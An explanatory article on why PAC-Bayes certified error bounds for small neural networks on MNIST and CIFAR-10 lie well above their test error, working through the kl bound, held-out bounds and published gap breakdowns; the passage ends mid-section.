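# Why certified error bounds for small neural networks lie above their test error

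## What does a certified error bound promise, and what is it compared with?

A generalisation bound is an upper limit, computed from data, on how often a trained predictor will make mistakes on new examples. For a long time these bounds were of little use for neural networks, because they came out above 100% for real networks. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) obtained useful bounds for small networks. They trained networks with between 326,000 and 2.4 million weights to sort images of handwritten digits into two groups, and computed bounds of 16% to 22% for noisy versions of these networks. The noisy networks misclassified a little over 3% of images kept out of training. Much of the research since then has tried to explain why the bounds are so far above the measured error.

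Most of the experiments use two image collections. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs of ten kinds of object, and is much harder to classify.

### The error nobody can observe

The *true risk* of a predictor is the probability that it errs on a fresh example from the distribution that produced the data. Nobody knows that distribution, so people cannot observe the true risk, only error rates on samples. The *training error* is the share of training examples that the predictor gets wrong. The *test error* is the share it gets wrong among examples not used in training, which is used to estimate the true risk.

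A *certificate* is a computed upper bound on the true risk that holds with a stated probability, the *confidence level*, usually written 1 − δ. The probability refers to the draw of the data. At a 95% level (δ = 0.05), if someone repeated the whole procedure on many independently drawn datasets, the certificate would fall below the true risk in at most 5% of the repetitions. This is not the probability that the bound holds for one particular network. The guarantee also assumes that the examples are independent draws from a single distribution, so a certificate computed on MNIST does not cover digits from a different scanner. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) identifies this assumption as the only one in this setting that nobody can verify.

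A bound is *non-vacuous* if it is lower than the trivial value. For an error rate, that value is 1 or, by a stricter standard, the error rate of random guessing, which is 50% for two equally common classes and 90% for ten. The *gap* is the certificate minus the test error, and it means little unless the report specifies which classifier's test error was used.

### Why training error and weight counts are not enough

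If a predictor is chosen before anyone looks at the data, its training error is an unbiased estimate of its true risk. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) notes that the estimate becomes biased once the choice of predictor depends on the dataset, as it does in training.

Training error can be a badly biased estimate of test error. Dziugaite and Roy trained a network with one hidden layer of 600 units on MNIST images whose labels they had replaced with coin flips. It reached a training error of 0.7% and a test error of 50.8%, about the same as guessing. The same architecture trained on the true labels had a training error of 0.1% and a test error of 1.8%. The two networks have the same shape, the same number of training images and nearly the same training error. A formula that uses only those three inputs gives nearly the same bound for both, and to be valid for both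 it has to return something near 50% or higher.

Classical bounds that count parameters are formulas of this sort. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2021) sets out the simplest version in an appendix. This version uses the union bound, by which the chance that at least one of several statements fails is at most the sum of their separate chances of failing. If a family contains M predictors and each one's bound has a failure probability of δ/M, all M bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. This adds a term (log M)/n to the bound, where n is the number of examples and the logarithm is natural.

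For a neural network, log M makes the bound too large to be useful. The 600-unit network has about 471,000 weights. Even if each weight could take only two values, log M would be about 326,000, and dividing by the 55,000 training images that Dziugaite and Roy used gives 5.9. A common form of the bound adds the square root of half that number to the training error. Even with zero training error, the bound would be 172%, which is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* (2025) similarly describes vacuous bounds as guarantees of an error below 200%.

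When weights can take more than two values, theorists replace log M with the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of predictors can label in every possible way. For neural networks, the VC dimension is typically at least the number of weights, so the bound drops below 1 only when there are about as many examples as weights. Dziugaite and Roy note that 72 hidden units in the first layer are already too many for MNIST, because each unit has a weight for each of the 784 pixels, which makes 56,448 weights for 55,000 images. They also tried a bound based on the size of the weights rather than their number, but with ordinary training it became vacuous within a fraction of the first pass through the data.

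### Prior, posterior and randomised network

The union bound can divide the failure probability δ unequally among predictors, giving predictor h the share P(h)·δ, as long as the shares are fixed in advance and add up to δ. The bound for h then contains log(1/P(h)) instead of log M, and this term is small for predictors with a large share. This method can tighten the bound, but it fails for continuous weights. If P is a bell curve over the weights, any exact setting of them has probability zero, so the term is infinite.

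PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") get round the problem by certifying a distribution over weight settings instead of a single setting. They involve two such distributions. The researcher fixes the *prior*, P, without using the data that the certificate is computed from. It is often a bell curve around zero or around the random weights from which training starts, though some researchers centre it on weights trained on a separate part of the data. The researcher chooses the *posterior*, Q, after seeing the data. Despite the names, Bayes' rule need not connect the two. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, warn against confusing such posteriors with Bayesian ones, because here the prior is just a reference point and the posterior can be any distribution.

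The bound covers the *randomised network*, which draws a fresh set of weights from Q for every new input and predicts with them. Its true risk and its training error are both averages over these draws. The *mean network*, an ordinary network whose weights are the mean of Q, is a different predictor.

### The PAC-Bayes-kl bound

Most certificates for small networks come from one inequality. Langford and Seeger proved the original version in 2001, and Maurer (2004), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, gave it its present form. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n examples, for all posteriors Q at once,

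kl(training error || true risk) ≤ ( KL(Q||P) + log(2√n/δ) ) / n.

Both errors are those of the randomised network. The lower-case kl on the left is the binary kl, a measure of how different two coins are:

kl(q||p) = q·log(q/p) + (1 − q)·log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The kl is zero when q = p and grows as p moves away from q. It also reflects that small error rates are easier to estimate precisely than moderate ones. The kl between 1% and 3% is about eleven times the kl between 40% and 42%, so the same right-hand side allows a much smaller gap above the training error when that error is low.

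The KL(Q||P) on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over Q of the logarithm of the ratio of Q's density to P's. Maurer interprets it as the information gained in specialising from the prior to the posterior, information that normally comes from the sample. Divided by n, it is the *divergence term*. The other term accounts for the confidence level and a technical factor of 2√n. With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.025, it contributes only about 0.00016.

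The proof is short. Write L̂(w) for the training error of the network with weights w, and L(w) for its true risk.

The opening move is a change of measure. For any function f of the weights, the average of f under Q is at most KL(Q||P) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under P. Take f(w) = n·kl(L̂(w)||L(w)). Because binary kl is convex, the kl between the two averaged error rates is no larger than the average of the kl's, and so

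n·kl(training error || true risk) ≤ KL(Q||P) + log X,

where X is the average of exp(n·kl(L̂(w)||L(w))) over weights drawn from the prior. The posterior no longer appears in X.

The next step, concentration, shows that X is small on average over datasets. For one fixed w, the number of training errors follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. Maurer proved that the expected value of exp(n·kl) is at most 2√n for n ≥ 8, whatever the bias. One can swap the average over weights with the average over datasets only because the prior does not depend on the data. The swap shows that the expected value of X is also at most 2√n.

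The proof then uses Markov's inequality, which states that a non-negative random quantity exceeds its mean divided by δ with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, X is at most 2√n/δ. Substituting this into the inequality above and dividing by n gives the bound. Because X does not involve Q, the bound holds for every posterior at once, and a researcher can search for the posterior with the smallest bound without adding a term for the search. Maurer considered Markov's inequality the loosest step. His factor of 2√n is at most twice as large as necessary, since he also showed that the expected value of X is at least √n for yes-or-no errors.

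### From the inequality to a number

The true risk appears inside the kl term, and no simple formula solves for it. The certificate is the largest p for which kl(training error || p) does not exceed the right-hand side, and a computer finds it numerically. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) still includes this method among the certificates it compares.

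For example, *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor, 2025) describes a network on MNIST with a training error of 0.174 and a divergence cost of 0.065, so the right-hand side is about 0.0652. At p = 0.30 the kl is 0.042, which is too small, and at p = 0.35 it is 0.076, which is too large. The solution is p = 0.335, the certificate the paper reports. Dziugaite and Roy solve for p with Newton's method. They start from the training error plus the square root of half the right-hand side, which is 0.355 here, and correct the guess five times using the slope of the kl. In this example the first correction gives 0.336.

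To get the right-hand side one needs KL(Q||P), and this is the main reason why researchers use normal distributions that treat all weights as independent. For two such distributions the divergence is a sum over the weights. If weight i has mean mᵢ and variance vᵢ under the prior, and mean μᵢ and variance sᵢ under the posterior, then

KL(Q||P) = ½ Σᵢ [ (μᵢ − mᵢ)²/vᵢ + sᵢ/vᵢ − 1 − log(sᵢ/vᵢ) ].

The first term measures how far a weight moves relative to the width of the prior. The rest measures the change in width and is zero when the two variances are equal. Moving one weight by one prior standard deviation adds 0.5 to the divergence. Halving its standard deviation adds about 0.32, so halving it for all 471,000 weights of the 600-unit network adds about 150,000, or 2.7 per training image, which makes the certificate useless. The posterior that Dziugaite and Roy found for that network had a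 divergence of 5,144, an average of about 0.01 per weight.

The left-hand side has a difficulty of its own. The training error of a randomised network is an average over infinitely many weight settings, and nobody can compute it exactly. The usual remedy is Monte Carlo sampling: draw m sets of weights from Q, measure the error of each on the training data, and average. This average could be too low by luck, so it needs a bound too. With probability at least 1 − δ′ over the draws,

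kl(sampled average || training error) ≤ log(2/δ′)/m,

and one inverts this exactly as before. The resulting upper bound on the training error then goes into the PAC-Bayes-kl bound, and the final certificate holds with probability at least 1 − δ − δ′. Dziugaite and Roy used 150,000 draws with δ′ = 0.01 and δ = 0.025, for a confidence level of 96.5%, and Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues kept the same settings. At training errors near 3%, so many draws add only 0.001 to 0.002. A thousand draws would add about 0.02. The step is therefore expensive in computing time but accounts for very little of the gap.

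### The held-out bound

A much simpler certificate, and the standard for judging all the others, comes from fixing a predictor and counting its mistakes on labelled examples kept out of training. Because the predictor did not depend on these examples, the number of mistakes k among m examples follows a binomial distribution whose parameter is the true risk. The certificate is the largest value p of the true risk at which k or fewer mistakes would still have a probability of at least δ. Langford calls this bound "essentially, perfectly tight" because, when the true risk is large enough, it fails with probability almost exactly δ.

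A network that misclassifies 100 of 10,000 held-out images has a test error of 1%. At 95% confidence, the held-out bound is 1.18%, because a network with a true risk of 1.18% would make 100 or fewer errors one time in twenty. Langford also gives two looser versions that need no binomial sums. One replaces the exact calculation with kl(test error || true risk) ≤ log(1/δ)/m and yields 1.26%. The other adds the square root of log(1/δ)/(2m) to the test error and yields 2.22%.

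Foong and colleagues point out that when the posterior equals the prior, making the divergence zero, the PAC-Bayes-kl bound and the kl version of the held-out bound differ only by a term of log(2√n)/n. With 60,000 examples, that term is about 0.0001. The gap between the two kinds of certificate on a dataset like MNIST therefore comes almost entirely from the divergence between the prior and a posterior chosen using the data, together with any extra error from the noise in the weights. In Dziugaite and Roy's experiments, held-out bounds were around 3%, while PAC-Bayes bounds were 16% to 22%.

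Despite those figures, there are practical and theoretical reasons to use the harder method. The practical reason is that held-out examples can't be used for training. *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* (2021) presents PAC-Bayes bounds as a possible way to learn from all the data and still get a certificate, which matters most when data are scarce. The theoretical reason is that a held-out bound doesn't explain the low error it certifies. A bound computed from the training data and the weights might, if it were tight, help explain why networks that can memorise random labels generalise at all.

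### Whose test error?

A single posterior yields several predictors with different test errors, and Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues report them all. For a fully connected network on MNIST, with a prior centred on the random initial weights, one of their training methods gave a certificate of 31.6%. The test error was 9.2% for the randomised network, 5.6% for the mean network, and 5.7% for a majority vote over 100 draws of the weights.

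The 9.2% is an estimate of the quantity the certificate bounds, so the gap of 22 percentage points between them is a fair measure of how loose the certificate is. The gap between the certificate and the 5.6% is 26 points, but nearly four of those come from the noise in the weights, which makes the randomised network a worse classifier. Improving the mathematics of the bound would not remove them while the noise stayed the same. Most people would rather deploy the mean network, which the 31.6% does not cover. The mean network does better here, as it often does, but the evidence for that comes from the test set, not the certificate.

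Papers do not always make the distinction easy to see. For the 600-unit network, Dziugaite and Roy report a certificate of 16.1%, a test error of 3.4% for the randomised network, and a test error of 1.8% for the network produced by ordinary training. That last network is not quite the mean network either, because the search for a good bound then shifted the means. The certificate is about five times the randomised network's test error and about nine times the ordinarily trained network's.

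## How large are the measured gaps, and what do they consist of?

### Two hidden units

The work that led to non-vacuous certificates for MNIST networks began in 2001, when Langford and Caruana trained networks with only two hidden units on two small problems in *(Not) Bounding the True Error*. The first was an artificial problem with 100 training examples, each containing 25 input numbers, only one of which depended on the label. The second used 200 examples from ADULT, a public dataset of census records. The artificial problem needed only one hidden unit, but they used two so that the network could overfit, meaning fit accidents of the training examples that do not recur in new ones.

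They turned each trained network into a randomised one by adding normally distributed noise to its weights. To set the noise level for each weight, they held the others fixed and searched for the level that raised the training error by a target of 5 percentage points on the artificial problem and 1 point on ADULT. Weights that hardly affect the predictions can take a lot of noise, and a weight with a wide posterior need not add much to the divergence. Adding noise to all the weights at once usually raised the error above the target, so they scaled every noise level down by the same factor until the error was back on target. Their prior was a normal distribution centred on zero, with the same width for every weight. They chose the width after seeing the data, from a list fixed in advance, and used a union bound to account for the choice.

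For comparison, Langford and Caruana computed a conventional bound for the ordinary network, based on the sizes of its weights. It was about 100 on both problems, although an error rate of 1 already means that every prediction is wrong. The PAC-Bayes bounds stayed below 1 and were two to three orders of magnitude lower. That ratio is only a rough guide, because the PAC-Bayes bounds come from inverting the binary kl, which can never give a value above 1, while the conventional formula has no upper limit. The theorem behind the conventional formula also leaves a constant unspecified, which Langford and Caruana had to guess. As a fairer check, they plotted the divergence plus the confidence term for the artificial problem. This sum stayed well below 100, the number of training examples, so the bound was non-vacuous by a clear margin.

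They also varied the amount of noise. More noise always reduced the divergence and raised the training error, so the bound was lowest at an intermediate level. The noise raised the error on new examples less than they had expected. On ADULT, they set the noise to raise the training error by one point, and it raised the error on new examples by about half a point.

### Binary MNIST

The artificial problem involved about 50 weights and 100 examples. The networks that Dziugaite and Roy studied had between 6 and 43 weights for every training image. At that size, changing one weight usually has no measurable effect on the training error, so testing weights one at a time cannot reveal which ones matter. Dziugaite and Roy instead used gradient descent on the bound to adjust all the noise levels together.

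They used fully connected networks with one to three hidden layers, and the task was to tell the digits 0–4 from the digits 5–9. The procedure had four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network for 20 passes through the data, starting from random weights.
2. Centre a posterior on the trained weights, and set the initial noise on each weight according to the weight's size. Centre the prior on the random starting weights.
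3. Take 200,000 gradient steps on the sum of a smooth stand-in for the training error and a simplified form of the PAC-Bayes penalty. At each step, draw one noisy copy of the network, estimate the gradient from it, and update the posterior means, the posterior variances and the width of the prior.
4. Round the prior's width to the nearest values on a fixed grid, keep whichever gives the better bound, and compute the certificate.

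The search in the third step moved the posterior means only a short distance relative to the noise. For every network trained on true labels, Dziugaite and Roy drew 10,000 sets of weights from the final posterior, and all of them lay further from the posterior mean than the originally trained weights did. The ordinary network's test error is therefore a reasonable stand-in for the mean network's test error, which they did not report.

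The table below shows their results, with the number of units in each hidden layer in the first column. The errors of the randomised networks are upper limits obtained by sampling and are at most about 0.2 points too high.

| Hidden layers | Weights | Test error, ordinary network | Training error, randomised network | Test error, randomised network | KL divergence | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
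| 600 | 471,000 | 1.8% | 2.8% | 3.4% | 5,144 | 16.1% |
| 1,200 | 943,000 | 1.8% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 5,977 | 17.9% |
| 300, 300 | 326,000 | 1.5% | 2.7% | 3.4% | 5,791 | 17.0% |
| 600, 600 | 832,000 | 1.6% | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6,534 | 18.6% |
| 1,200, 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 2.9% | 3.5% | 8,558 | 22.3% |
| 600, 600, 600 | 1,193,000 | 1.3% | 2.7% | 3.2% | 7,861 | 20.1% |
| 600, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8% | 11.2% | 50.3% | 201,131 | 135.2% |

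On true labels, the certified bound exceeds the randomised network's test error by 12.7 to 18.8 percentage points, although held-out bounds put that error near 3%.

The certificates grow slowly with the size of the network. The largest network has about seven times as many weights as the smallest, but its divergence is only about one and a half times as large. This was a large improvement on bounds that count weights. However, the order of the certificates does not match the order of the ordinary networks' test errors. The network with three hidden layers has the lowest test error but the second-highest certificate, and the 600-unit network has the lowest certificate but shares the highest test error.

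For the 600-unit network, noise in the weights accounts for 1.6 of the 14.3 points between the ordinary network's test error and the certificate. The randomised network's training error is 2.8%. The terms for confidence and for the choice of the prior's width raise the bound to about 3.3%, and the divergence adds nearly 13 points, which is almost all of the gap for this network.

The random-label run has a true risk of 50%, so its certificate of 135% is far higher than necessary. A posterior equal to the prior would have zero divergence and a training error near 50%, giving a certificate of about 52%. Dziugaite and Roy remark that the search would ideally have moved toward that posterior. Instead, it ended at one that fitted most of the random labels and had a divergence of about 3.7 per training image. A certificate therefore depends on the posterior the search reaches as well as on the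 inequality.

### All ten digits

García-Pérez and colleagues later applied similar methods to the full ten-class version of MNIST, using a network with two hidden layers of 600 units. They centred the prior on the random starting weights and gave it the same width for every weight. They started the posterior at the prior, rather than at a trained network as Dziugaite and Roy had, and then adjusted it with 100 passes of gradient descent on a bound.

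They compared three training objectives (the functions that training minimises), each derived differently from the PAC-Bayes-kl bound. The best certificate, the 33.5% worked out above, came from an objective they call f_rts. The randomised network had a test error of 16.3% and the mean network 9.6%.

Even the mean network's test error of 9.6% is high for MNIST. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained the same architecture in the ordinary way, with no bound in the objective, and got a test error of 1.5%. García-Pérez and colleagues therefore lost about eight points of accuracy by training their network to have a low bound. Comparing the certificate with the mean network's error leaves out this loss, which also matters to someone deciding whether to deploy a certified network.

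The certificate also depends on the type of network. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, as well as a fully connected one. With a prior centred on random weights, the convolutional network's certificate was 21.7%, about ten points lower than their best for the fully connected network. The randomised convolutional network's test error was 5.1%, so the gap was still more than 16 points.

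### CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, certificates with data-free priors are much weaker. García-Pérez and colleagues used small convolutional networks of four or five layers and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. Their four-layer networks had average certificates between 73.8% and 84.1%, while random guessing has an error rate of 90%. The lowest average, 73.8%, came from the smallest network, which had 9,946 weights. A four-layer network with 315,722 weights, about 32 times as many, had a best average of 75.8%.

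They give no test errors for these networks, so nobody can compute a gap from their results. For the network with the 73.8% certificate, the randomised version misclassified up to 58.7% of the training images. The divergence adds about 14 points to that, and the confidence term adds about one. Most of the certificate is therefore the training error of a network that has learned rather little. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained deeper networks of 9 to 15 layers on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and got test errors between 14% and 20%.

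In some runs, the network learned nothing. For a five-layer network with 12,266 weights, two of the three objectives left the divergence at 0.000 per example and the certificate above 90%. The posterior had stayed at the prior, where the network's predictions are no better than guesses. The same happened with larger networks. Training starts with a divergence of zero, so any movement of the posterior raises the divergence, and it lowers the bound only if the training error falls enough to compensate. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had observed a milder form of this problem, in which the divergence tends to dominate the objective and the posterior often cannot move far from the prior.

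The 84.1% average probably also combines successful and failed runs. Two standard deviations across the ten seeds was 10.1 points, compared with about one point for the other two objectives on the same network, and the average divergence term was only 0.006. One would expect this pattern if some runs had stayed close to the prior and others had moved away from it.

García-Pérez and colleagues' claim that these results are the first non-vacuous bounds on CIFAR-10 for neural networks is too broad as worded. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had already reported CIFAR-10 certificates as low as 16.7%, using priors centred on weights trained on part of the data. The published version of García-Pérez and colleagues' work, García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernandez and Shawe-Taylor (2026), in *Advances in PAC-Bayesian certification of deep neural networks*, restricts the claim to bounds on the error rate that are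 not data-dependent.

García-Pérez and colleagues seem to be the first to obtain a clearly non-vacuous CIFAR-10 certificate for a network with normally distributed noise on its weights and a data-free prior, meaning one that uses no training data. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) had already obtained a CIFAR-10 certificate of 58.2% with a data-free prior in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, but they compressed the network into a short description and certified the compressed network, with no noise in its weights. When they ran the method of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with a data-free prior, they got 89.9%, barely better than guessing.

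### A breakdown of one gap

For the network trained with f_rts in the MNIST experiments of García-Pérez and colleagues, the mean network's test error was 9.6% and the certificate was 33.5%, a difference of 23.9 points. Their measurements are detailed enough to divide this difference into four steps.

The first part of the gap comes from **noise in the weights**. Replacing the mean network with the randomised network raises the test error by 6.7 points, from 9.6% to 16.3%. Both figures are measurements on the same 10,000 test images, so this increase does not depend on any bound.

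**Moving from test images to training images** raises the error by another 1.1 points, to 17.4%. About 0.3 points of this increase come from the allowance for sampling the weights, and the other 0.8 from the randomised network doing slightly worse on the training images than on the test images.

**The confidence term** adds 0.7 points at δ = 0.025. If the posterior had this training error and no divergence from the prior, this term would be the only addition, and the certificate would be 18.1%.

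**The divergence** accounts for everything else. The divergence cost of 0.065 brings the certificate to 33.5%, an increase of 15.4 points.

The four steps (6.7, 1.1, 0.7 and 15.4 points) add up to the 23.9-point gap. The divergence accounts for 64% of the gap, the noise for 28%, and the two small steps together for about 8%.

The second step also rules out overfitting as an explanation, because the randomised network's test error is slightly lower than its training error. The certificate is high because the inequality has to hold for every posterior with the same training error and divergence, including any that did overfit, and the formula contains nothing that distinguishes this posterior from those.

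Uncertainty about the test error doesn't explain the gap either. A held-out bound for the mean network, computed from its errors on the 10,000 test images with the same δ, would be about 10.4%, less than one percentage point above the test error.

### The same network with a different posterior

García-Pérez and colleagues trained the same architecture on the same data with another objective, f_pbq, which is based on a looser formula. In this run, the mean network had a test error of 14.1% and the randomised network 29.2%, so noise added 15.1 percentage points. The bounded training error was 30.1%, which the confidence term raises to about 30.9%. The divergence term was 0.033, and the reported certificate was 42.5%. Inverting the binary kl with these inputs gives 42.6%, which agrees to within rounding.

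Noise now accounts for 53% of the 28.4-point gap between the mean network and the certificate, and divergence for 41%. The order of these two main causes has reversed, although the architecture, dataset and type of prior are the same. The randomised network's test error is again lower than its training error.

The f_pbq posterior had a certificate nine points higher than the f_rts posterior, although its divergence added half as much to the bound. The lower divergence reduced the certificate by 3.8 points, but the noise added 8.4 points more than it did for f_rts, and the mean network was 4.5 points less accurate. A posterior that stays close to the prior keeps the divergence low, but its network is also more likely to have learned less and to make predictions that noise can easily change.

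Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues certified the same architecture, also with a prior centred on random weights, and published the same measurements for four more posteriors. The table below shows the results of applying the four steps to all seven runs, in order of how much the divergence adds. The noise and divergence columns show how many percentage points each contributes. The two small steps account for the rest, which is never more than two points.

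| Run | Divergence cost | Test error, mean network | Added by noise | Added by divergence | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| García-Pérez and colleagues, f_pbq | 0.033 | 14.1% | 15.1 | 11.6 | 42.5% |
| García-Pérez and colleagues, f_mb | 0.052 | 11.0% | 8.7 | 14.2 | 35.6% |
| García-Pérez and colleagues, f_rts | 0.065 | 9.6% | 6.7 | 15.4 | 33.5% |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, f_classic | 0.081 | 8.5% | 5.6 | 17.1 | 33.0% |
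| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, f_quad | 0.138 | 5.6% | 3.6 | 21.5 | 31.6% |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, f_lambda | 0.186 | 4.3% | 3.0 | 24.8 | 32.8% |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, f_bbb | 0.686 | 1.7% | 1.2 | 52.5 | 55.2% |

From the top of the table to the bottom, the share of the gap that comes from noise falls from 53% to 2%, and the share from divergence rises from 41% to 98%. The last run is extreme because its objective gives the divergence only a tenth of its usual weight. This produces a mean network nearly as accurate as one from ordinary training, but with a certificate of 55.2%. The last run is also the only one in which the randomised network's test error (2.9%) was higher than its bounded training error (2.4%). This slight overfitting accounts for about half a point of a gap of more than 50 points.

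The certificates are lowest in the middle of the table, as Langford and Caruana had found when they varied the noise in their small networks. Between divergence terms of 0.065 and 0.186, the certificate stays within two points, while the mean network's test error falls from 9.6% to 4.3%. Choosing a network by its certificate alone therefore means relying on small differences in the bound to choose among networks with very different test errors.

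These seven runs are not a controlled experiment, because the two groups tuned their training separately, and tuning can matter as much as the objective. The objectives f_pbq and f_quad come from the same formula, yet the divergence terms of their posteriors differ by a factor of four, and their certificates differ by 11 points. The table is good evidence that the shares can vary widely for a single architecture, but weaker evidence about the effect of any particular objective.

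### Why the parts cannot be removed one at a time

The parts of a breakdown do not equal the reductions from removing them, even as arithmetic, because the binary kl is not linear. The breakdown assigns 6.7 points of the f_rts network's certificate to noise. Suppose removing that noise lowered the training error from 17.4% to 10.7% and left the divergence term at 0.065. The certificate would then fall by 8.5 points, to 25.0%. The same divergence adds fewer points when the training error is smaller, so removing the noise would also remove part of what the breakdown assigns to divergence.

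In practice the divergence would rise above 0.065, because reducing the noise requires narrowing the posterior, and a posterior that is already no wider than the prior moves further from it as it narrows. Halving the noise on every weight would make the certificate useless, as it would for the 600-unit network. Reducing the noise only on the weights where it does the most damage would increase the divergence much less. But the gradient search already makes changes of this kind, and it stops when it can find no more that lower its objective.

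The same problem arises when a researcher improves the formula. If the researcher uses the improved formula only to recompute the certificate of an existing posterior, the noise doesn't change and the gain is easy to attribute. If the researcher also puts it in the training objective, training produces a new posterior with a different mean network, amount of noise and divergence, as happened between f_pbq and f_rts. All the parts of the certificate then change at once, and some can get larger even though the certificate gets smaller.

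## How much does the formula of the bound matter?

The certificates in the tables above all come from inverting the binary kl by computer. Many published PAC-Bayes bounds instead replace the binary kl with a simpler function that never exceeds it, which gives a formula that people can evaluate by hand and differentiate during training. The resulting bound is valid but looser.

A looser formula can raise a certificate when a researcher uses it to compute the final number or to train the network. The researcher can calculate the first increase directly but needs experiments to measure the second.

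### The simplified forms

In the PAC-Bayes-kl bound, p is the training error, q is a possible value of the true risk, and K is the right-hand side, which is the divergence term plus the small confidence term. The exact certificate is the largest q for which kl(p||q) is at most K.

When q is close to p, the binary kl is approximately (q − p)²/(2p(1 − p)). The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, and several of the simplified bounds differ only in what replaces it.

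Pinsker's inequality, kl(p||q) ≥ 2(q − p)², amounts to using the largest possible variance, 1/4. Solving it for q gives a version of the bound that McAllester published in 1999. The quadratic bound of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues uses q instead of 1/4, which is better for accurate classifiers because the variance of a rare event is close to its probability. The lambda bound of Thiemann and colleagues (2017) starts from the same inequality as the quadratic bound and adds a free parameter λ between 0 and 2. It holds for all λ at once, and at the best λ it equals the quadratic bound.

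García-Pérez and colleagues tightened two existing formulas. They replaced q with q(1 − p) in the quadratic bound and called the result the tighter refined Pinsker bound. They also reduced one term from 2K to K in a bound by Tolstikhin and Seldin (2013).

Under Catoni's bound (2007), the true risk is at most (1 − exp(−ap − K′))/(1 − exp(−a)), where a is a positive number fixed in advance and K′ is K without the factor of 2√n in the confidence term. Foong and colleagues showed that the best a gives exactly the value of the kl inversion with K′ in place of K. But the best a depends on the training error, so a researcher has to guess a good value beforehand or use a union bound over a list of candidates.

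The table below gives the values of these bounds for two networks from the previous section. The first is the ten-digit MNIST network trained with f_rts (p = 0.174, K = 0.0652). The second is Dziugaite and Roy's 600-unit network (p = 0.028, K about 0.094).

| Bound | Upper limit on the true risk | Ten-digit network | 600-unit network |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-Bayes-kl | numerical inversion | 33.5% | 16.1% |
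| Catoni, best a | (1 − exp(−ap − K′)) / (1 − exp(−a)) | 33.5% | 16.1% |
| Pinsker | p + √(K/2) | 35.5% | 24.5% |
| Tighter refined Pinsker | (√(p + K(1−p)/2) + √(K(1−p)/2))² | 37.5% | 23.5% |
| Refined Tolstikhin–Seldin | p + K + √(2pK) | 39.0% | 19.5% |
| Quadratic | (√(p + K/2) + √(K/2))² | 40.3% | 24.1% |
| Lambda, best λ | p/(1 − λ/2) + K/(λ(1 − λ/2)) | 40.3% | 24.1% |
| Tolstikhin–Seldin | p + 2K + √(2pK) | 45.5% | 28.9% |

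No closed formula is always the tightest. Pinsker's bound is the tightest for the first network, and the refined Tolstikhin–Seldin bound is the tightest for the second. The quadratic bound is tighter than Pinsker's only when the resulting certificate is below 25%, where q equals the variance of 1/4 that Pinsker's inequality assumes. The refined Tolstikhin–Seldin bound is always tighter than both the original and the quadratic bound. It is tighter than Pinsker's when √K + √(2p) is less than about 0.71, which requires a moderate divergence and a small training error, always below 25%. The tighter refined Pinsker bound always improves on the quadratic one and is the best closed formula at large training errors. García-Pérez and colleagues mapped which bound is tightest for each combination of p and K, and found that Pinsker's is tightest over the largest area.

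Using a closed formula can loosen the bound substantially. Dziugaite and Roy would have had to report 24.5% instead of 16.1% if they had stopped at Pinsker's bound. This loss is easy to avoid, because inverting the binary kl takes a computer almost no time. Dziugaite and Roy, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, and García-Pérez and colleagues all did so, whatever formula they trained with, so none of the gaps in the previous section's tables come from evaluating a loose formula. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* reports that, in experiments with language-model judges, Pinsker-type bounds were on average about 0.015 looser than a generalised Catoni bound, and the lambda and quadratic bounds were about 0.069 looser.

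### Training on one loss and certifying another

Training with a bound raises the same difficulty whether the bound uses Pinsker or Catoni. For any fixed draw of the weights, a tiny change in them usually leaves every prediction the same, so the classification error has a gradient of zero and gradient descent cannot reduce it. Researchers therefore train on the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label.

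Cross-entropy has no upper limit, but these bounds need a loss between 0 and 1. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues therefore raise any probability below 0.00001 to that value and divide the loss by its new maximum, about 11.5. The bounded loss is on a very different scale from the classification error. If a network gives the correct digit a probability just under one half and a wrong digit slightly more, its classification error is 1 but its loss is only 0.06. For the f_rts network, the average loss on the training data was 0.050 and the classification error was 0.174.

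After training, both groups compute a separate certificate for the classification error. The posterior with the lowest bound on the cross-entropy need not have the lowest bound on the error, and two published runs suggest how large the mismatch can be. The objectives f_quad and f_pbq, whose certificates differed by 11 points in the previous section, both apply the quadratic formula to the bounded cross-entropy. With the reported losses and divergences, the formula gives about 0.33 for the f_quad posterior of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues and 0.20 for the f_pbq posterior of García-Pérez and colleagues. This assumes that both groups scaled the loss in the same way, which seems likely because the ratio of error to loss is similar in the two runs. García-Pérez and colleagues minimised the function much more successfully, but their certificate for the classification error was higher. Pérez-Ortiz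 and colleagues chose their training settings by this certificate, which probably helped.

### Why the gradient matters more than the value

A formula can give a bound several points too high and still be a good training objective. If the excess were the same everywhere, the minimum would be in the same place. García-Pérez and colleagues argue that the direction of the gradient is what counts.

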